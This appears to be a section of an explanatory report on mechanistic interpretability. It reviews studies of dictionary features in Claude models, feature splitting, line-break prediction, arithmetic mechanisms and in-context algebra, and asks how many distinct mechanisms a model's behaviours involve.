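In 2024, Anthropic trained three dictionaries on its language model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Its researchers then searched for features that matched particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts of each kind. For each concept, they gave the model a short phrase that named it and took the five features most active on the last token. A language model described what each feature responded to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the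 concept.

Elements that are common in text almost always had a feature, while rare ones did not, and larger dictionaries had features for rarer elements. The other categories followed the same pattern. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature if its name made up slightly less than 1/n of the text, where n is the number of features in the dictionary that ever became active. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million active features, so its threshold was slightly below one token in 12 million. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion active features.

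To compare this rule with the quantization model, suppose that each feature stands for one quantum and that dictionaries pick up quanta strictly in order of frequency. A dictionary with 12 times as many features would then reach quanta that are 15 times rarer if α is 0.083, or 32 times rarer if α is 0.4. Under Anthropic's rule, they are about 12 times rarer, which is closer to the result for α = 0.083, the value that gives the longer tail.

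This is weak support for the model, because word frequencies alone could produce a similar result, as with the sizes of QDG's clusters. It is also unclear whether the order reflects Claude's training or the autoencoder's. Anthropic trained the autoencoder on text very similar to Claude's training data, so a concept that was rare for Claude was also rare for the autoencoder.

A model can represent a concept that has no feature of its own in the dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. The model may represent the others by combining broader features, just as "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

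Conversely, separate features for the elements need not mean separate mechanisms, since a single procedure could look up facts about all of them.

### Feature splitting

The smallest of the three dictionaries had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. This is called feature splitting, where a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones that point in similar directions. Claude was the same in all three cases, so equating features with mechanisms would give three different counts for one model. Larger dictionaries also add concepts that are missing from smaller ones. For example, the two larger dictionaries had a group of features about earthquakes with no apparent counterpart in the smallest.

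Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026) propose a way to tell which features are not just artifacts of the dictionary's size. They assume that a model builds each of its vectors from a few "atomic" features drawn from a very long fixed list, and prove that under certain conditions this list is essentially unique. Any shorter list that described the same vectors exactly would need at least twice as many features for some inputs.

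Their theory also explains splitting. In a simple example, a model has atomic features for pets, dogs and cats, and every text about pets concerns either a dog or a cat. A dictionary with room for only one feature will learn something close to "pet". With room for two, it does best to learn "pet dog" and "pet cat", so the general feature disappears. With room for three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately.

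This suggests three tests for an atomic feature. It should have a match in every larger dictionary, appear in dictionaries trained on different text, and, if it disappears through splitting, come back as the dictionary grows further.

Peng and colleagues tried these tests on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a close match in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. Principal component analysis, an older way to find important directions, was much less stable, with a median overlap of 1%.

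They also found a general feature that disappeared and came back as the dictionaries grew. In the smallest dictionary, one feature responded to nearly all inputs beginning with "a", including 96% of those beginning with "ab". In a dictionary of 2,048 features, the matching feature responded to only 24% of the "ab" inputs, because "ab" had its own feature. In the largest dictionary it responded to 95% of them, although "ab" still had its own feature. The drop disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many features at once as the largest ones did. Splitting may therefore result mainly from too strict a limit on how many features can be active on one input.

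The proposed tests make the choice of features less arbitrary, but they don't give a total number of features, because more pass as the dictionary grows. The theorem's guarantee is also weak when the tail is long. If the atoms' frequencies followed the quantization model's power law, the theorem would guarantee that a dictionary of size m recovers a number of atoms proportional to m^(α/(α+1)). For the largest dictionary here, that expression equals 29 if α is 0.4 and less than 3 if α is 0.083. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

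Nobody yet knows whether features inside a language model are equally stable, and Peng and colleagues name this as a next step. A complete list of stable features would include both "a" and "ab", but it would not show whether the network uses the same computation for both. To find that out, researchers have to trace how the network uses its features.

### Line breaking

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of limited width. QDG had found this skill as one cluster in the smallest Pythia model, which is far smaller than Haiku. They removed the line breaks from varied prose and put them back so that no line exceeded a chosen width, between 15 and 150 characters. The model usually predicted the breaks correctly by the third line.

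The model receives tokens, with no indication of how many characters each contains, so it has to work out four quantities:

1. the number of characters in the current line so far;
2. the maximum width, which it estimates from earlier lines;
3. the number of characters that remain;
4. the length of the word it expects next.

In one prompt, lines are limited to 50 characters and the current line has 42, which leaves 8. The next word, "aluminum", takes 10 with its space and full stop, so the model predicts a line break.

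Gurnee and colleagues found ten features for the number of characters in a line. One is active when the line has between 35 and 55 characters, another between 45 and 65, and so on, with wider ranges for longer lines. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths give a more precise count.

The researchers then averaged the model's activations separately for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation between them. The ten features mark positions along this curve. When the researchers replaced the model's position on the curve with the average position for a different count, the model's line breaks changed accordingly. Removing the six dimensions raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break.

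The curve has practical advantages for the network. A separate dimension for each count would take up a lot of room, while a straight line would either put neighbouring counts too close together or require very long vectors. A curve can also be rotated, and certain attention heads rotate it so that the current count lines up with a slightly larger line width. They then attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width. One such head cannot distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

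Whether line breaking counts as one mechanism or many depends on the description, but it is better to count one mechanism with several steps than one per feature. The same group of attention heads builds the whole curve, and the same rotation works for every width, so a researcher who understood how the model handles lines of 40 characters would also understand lines of 90. Ten features represent the current character count, and other families represent the width, the remaining space and the final decision. Disabling the feature for 35 to 55 characters might disrupt line breaks only in that range, which would make it look like a separate mechanism for lines of medium length.

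The number ten is not entirely arbitrary, since dictionaries of different sizes contained features with very similar ranges. But Gurnee and colleagues did see some splitting. Three features covered roughly the same range of 20 to 45 characters but differed in how they responded to the line width. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces a "complexity tax", because an account in terms of features can be correct and still be much more complicated than necessary.

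The general mechanism may also have exceptions. Some of the counting heads respond to the string "@@", which separates sections in lists of changes to code, where restarting the count can make sense. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, it interfered with these heads and disrupted the predicted line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly symbols from code. They did not study documents with varying line widths, or special cases such as links and footnotes in markup. One general computation could therefore handle most line breaks while a tail of special rules handles the rest.

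We also can't assume the small Pythia model uses the same curve. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applies the same set-up to openly available models and reports that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

### Arithmetic

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each apply to some problems. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, none of which had extra training on arithmetic. Arithmetic seems an even better candidate for one general procedure, since the rule for addition is the same for every pair of numbers.

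Their prompts were short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =", covering all four basic operations. They replaced the output of one attention head or MLP at a time with its output on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". They looked for heads and MLPs whose replacement made the model less likely to answer 158 or more likely to answer 38. They used 100 problems per operation to find the circuit and another 100 to test it.

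A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the final position, where MLPs in the middle and late layers produce the answer. The circuit preserved 96% of the model's performance when the researchers replaced everything outside it with average values. They measured performance by comparing the score of the correct answer with the highest score of any answer. Because the circuit included most of the MLPs, we learn little from this result about how the model calculates.

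In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each middle or late layer, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough to preserve most of the performance. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were important only for that operation.

One neuron is most active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Many others respond to equally simple patterns, such as one of the two numbers falling in a certain range. It takes several of these simple rules together to give the answer. For instance, a rule for results between 150 and 180 and a rule for results ending in 8 would leave only 158, 168 and 178, and a third rule could narrow these to one.

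Nikankin and colleagues wrote a program to compare the problems that activated each neuron with the problems that a rule should cover. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation implemented at least one recognisable rule. A match required only 60% overlap, so some of these neurons may do more than implement the rules they matched.

If each neuron counts as a mechanism, arithmetic uses thousands. Many of them act together on every problem, and each contributes to many problems, not just unusual ones. A modest sample of problems was enough to find neurons that also worked on new problems. This resembles Michaud's account of scaling in which mechanisms learned later are common but each helps only a little.

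*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) offers a different explanation of how language models add, including GPT-J, which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. In this account, the model represents each number as a point on a helix, a curve that rises as it winds round, and adds numbers by a method the paper calls the Clock algorithm. To add 8 and 7 on a clock face with ten hours, we turn the hand eight hours from 0 and then seven more. The hand ends at 5, the last digit of 15. Several circles of different sizes and the height on the helix can together identify the whole number.

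In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers to the final position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert this into an answer. A formula with nine parameters fits some of the model's internal states better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions. The paper finds a similar helix for the sum in two other models and takes this as strong evidence that they use the same algorithm.

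The two accounts may be compatible. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 could be detecting one part of a circle, and one that responds to a range could be detecting part of the helix's height. The thousands of narrow rules would then be pieces of a more general computation, like the features along the line-length curve. If so, changing the position on the helix should predictably change the behaviour of many heuristic neurons; otherwise, some of them should keep responding as they did before the change.

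Nikankin and colleagues agree that periodic representations of numbers play a role, but only within a more complex mechanism. The Clock algorithm also covers only addition, so it does not explain the neurons that matter for multiplication or division. Arithmetic as a whole probably needs more than one mechanism, even if addition needs only one.

*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) cites two later studies whose results also differ. Deng and colleagues (2026) found that models with extra training on arithmetic rely on symbolic patterns instead of partial products, the intermediate results in long multiplication. Bai and colleagues (2025) found that a method of training models to reason internally did produce partial products, along with periodic representations of numbers. The mechanism may therefore depend on how a model learned arithmetic as well as on the task.

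### In-context algebra

Todd and colleagues' experiments, which trained small transformers on finite groups, are the clearest case of several mechanisms for one kind of problem. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements to give an element of the same set, subject to certain rules. For example, the hours on a clock face form a group under addition.

Each training sequence is a list of facts such as "dc = c", where letters stand for elements. The letters change meaning from one sequence to the next, so the network cannot memorise what "d" does and has to work it out from earlier facts. The main network has four layers with eight attention heads each.

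A correct answer does not show which rule the network used, because more than one rule may give that answer. To complete "dp =", the network could find "dp = p" earlier in the sequence and copy the answer. It could also infer from "dc = c" that d is the identity element, which leaves every other element unchanged, so "dp" must equal p.

Todd and colleagues proposed five rules:

- **Verbatim copying:** find the same fact earlier in the sequence.
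- **Commutative copying:** find the same fact with the two letters swapped, which works in many groups but not all.
- **Identity recognition:** if one letter is the identity, answer with the other.
- **Cancellation:** start with all the letters in the same group and rule out those that other facts make impossible.
- **Associativity:** combine several facts to derive a new one.

They first wrote a program for each rule and counted the problems it solved. They ran the programs in the order above, each only on the problems that earlier programs had left unsolved. They then tested the network on sequences designed to be solvable by the intended rule but not by copying, except when they were testing copying itself.

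| Rule | Share of ordinary problems | Share when copying is impossible | Network's accuracy on targeted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | 67.9% | – | 100% |
| Commutative copying | 12.1% | – | 98% |
| Identity recognition | 4.2% | 28.7% | 99% |
| Cancellation | 2.7% | 39.1% | 97% |
| Associativity | 3.6% | 16.9% | 60% |

The shares are averages over sequences with different numbers of facts, and the accuracies are for sequences of 50 facts. Together, the rules cover about 90% of ordinary problems, while the network solves about 92%. The rules form a short list rather than a long tail, though the task is much more limited than language.

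The totals overstate the agreement, because the programs count the problems a rule could solve, whether or not the network uses that rule to solve them. Associativity accounts for 16.9 percentage points when copying is impossible, but the network solves only about 60% of problems designed to test associativity. Unless those problems are harder than usual, some of the network's correct answers on other problems must come from something else.

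The order of the programs also affects the shares. Copying explains most of the behaviour, but someone who studied only ordinary sequences might overlook rules that matter a great deal when copying is impossible.

Todd and colleagues then took the output of one attention head on a sequence where copying works and inserted it into a sequence where copying doesn't. Doing this with head 3.6, in the last layer, raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average. No other head had an effect above 0.08. Head 3.6 was also the only head with a strong effect on commutative copying. When they added a false copy of the fact, the head promoted both the true and the false answer.

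Identity recognition depends on one head that promotes both letters in the question and another, head 3.6, that suppresses the letter earlier facts mark as the identity. When the researchers steered the network's activations towards their usual state for identity questions, the network favoured both letters about equally. When they also added a false fact that marked one letter as the identity, it favoured the other letter.

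For cancellation, they found one set of directions in the activations that represents the possible answers and another that represents the answers to rule out. When they swapped the first set between two sequences, the network's answer matched their account's prediction 99.8% of the time.

The rules also appear at different times in training. The network first learns to place equals signs and commas. It then learns which letters belong together and begins to promote both letters of a question. Verbatim copying appears suddenly, followed by commutative copying. Identity recognition and cancellation improve together more gradually, and associativity comes last. Todd and colleagues saw the same order across random seeds and several versions of the experiment.

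This partly fits the quantization model, since the network learns the most useful rule, verbatim copying, well before most of the others. But it gets about half of identity questions right when it has learned only to promote both letters, so learning part of a rule already improves its answers. Todd and colleagues also suggest that identity recognition and cancellation improve together because both depend on suppressing wrong answers. These rules seem to be combinations of smaller parts rather than indivisible units.

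### Counting components and counting mechanisms

Head 3.6 copies facts in either order and also suppresses the identity element, so one component contributes to at least three of the five rules. In line breaking, by contrast, several heads work together on one computation. Counting components can therefore give too low or too high a number of mechanisms:

| Behaviour | Components found | Possible count of mechanisms |
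|---|---|---|
| Tracking the length of a line | 10 features; 11 attention heads | 1 |
| Addition | 3,200 important neurons in Llama3-8B | 1 if the neurons are parts of the Clock algorithm, otherwise many |
| Copying facts in algebra | 1 main attention head | 1 or 2, depending on whether reversed facts count separately |

The number of components can also depend on a model's architecture. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models. In Pythia, each attention head has its own keys, which determine where it attends, and its own values, which hold the information it copies. In Qwen2.5, groups of heads share keys and values. Venkatesh disabled heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until a model had lost 80% of its performance. For repeating random tokens, this took 22 and 28 heads in the two larger Pythia models but only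 2 to 6 in the Qwen2.5 models. For recalling facts that all the models in a family knew, it took 50 to 135 heads in Pythia and one in Qwen2.5, although the paper's text gives eight for the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

These results do not mean that Pythia has 50 mechanisms for recalling facts and Qwen2.5 has one. Disabling a shared set of keys and values affects every head that uses it, which is seven heads in the largest Qwen2.5 model. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for recalling facts and the most important head for working out who received a gift are both in the first layer. Early heads supply information to the whole network, so a task may fail without one even if later layers do most of the computation. Venkatesh also notes that the two families differ in their training data and methods, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of shared keys and values.

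Researchers could test whether the algebra network's rules are separate mechanisms by disabling the suppression of wrong answers and checking whether identity recognition and cancellation both fail while copying still works. Testing components one at a time is not enough when a single head performs several functions.

### Broad behaviours with few mechanisms and narrow ones with several

A behaviour can cover many kinds of text and still depend mainly on one computation. Line breaks occur in emails, court rulings and computer code, but the model can predict most of them by comparing the space left on the line with the length of the next word. The algebra task is much narrower, yet the network uses several rules because the facts it needs are not always available. If the answer has already appeared, the network can copy it. Otherwise it has to use another relation between the facts.

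As with copying and number names, the variety of inputs is a poor guide to the number of mechanisms. Whether the inputs share a structure that the network can represent conveniently may matter more. Researchers have found circles or helices in many networks that learn arithmetic with ordinary number tokens. When Todd and colleagues removed the tokens' fixed meanings, their network learned symbolic rules instead. Networks can therefore learn different mechanisms for similar problems, depending on what information the tokens carry.

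We can't infer from these three behaviours how often a broad behaviour has a long tail of mechanisms, because the researchers all made choices that favour behaviours with short explanations. Gurnee and colleagues recommend tasks that a model performs consistently well, since these are more likely to have clear mechanisms. Nikankin and colleagues kept only problems that the models answered correctly, with numbers short enough to fit in one token. Todd and colleagues designed their task to separate the possible rules.

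None of the studies tested the prediction that new mechanisms will keep appearing as examples become more numerous and varied. For a fairer test, researchers would choose behaviours at random, perhaps from groups of tokens in ordinary text, and include the examples on which the model does badly. They would then have to trace behaviours that they had no reason to expect to be simple.
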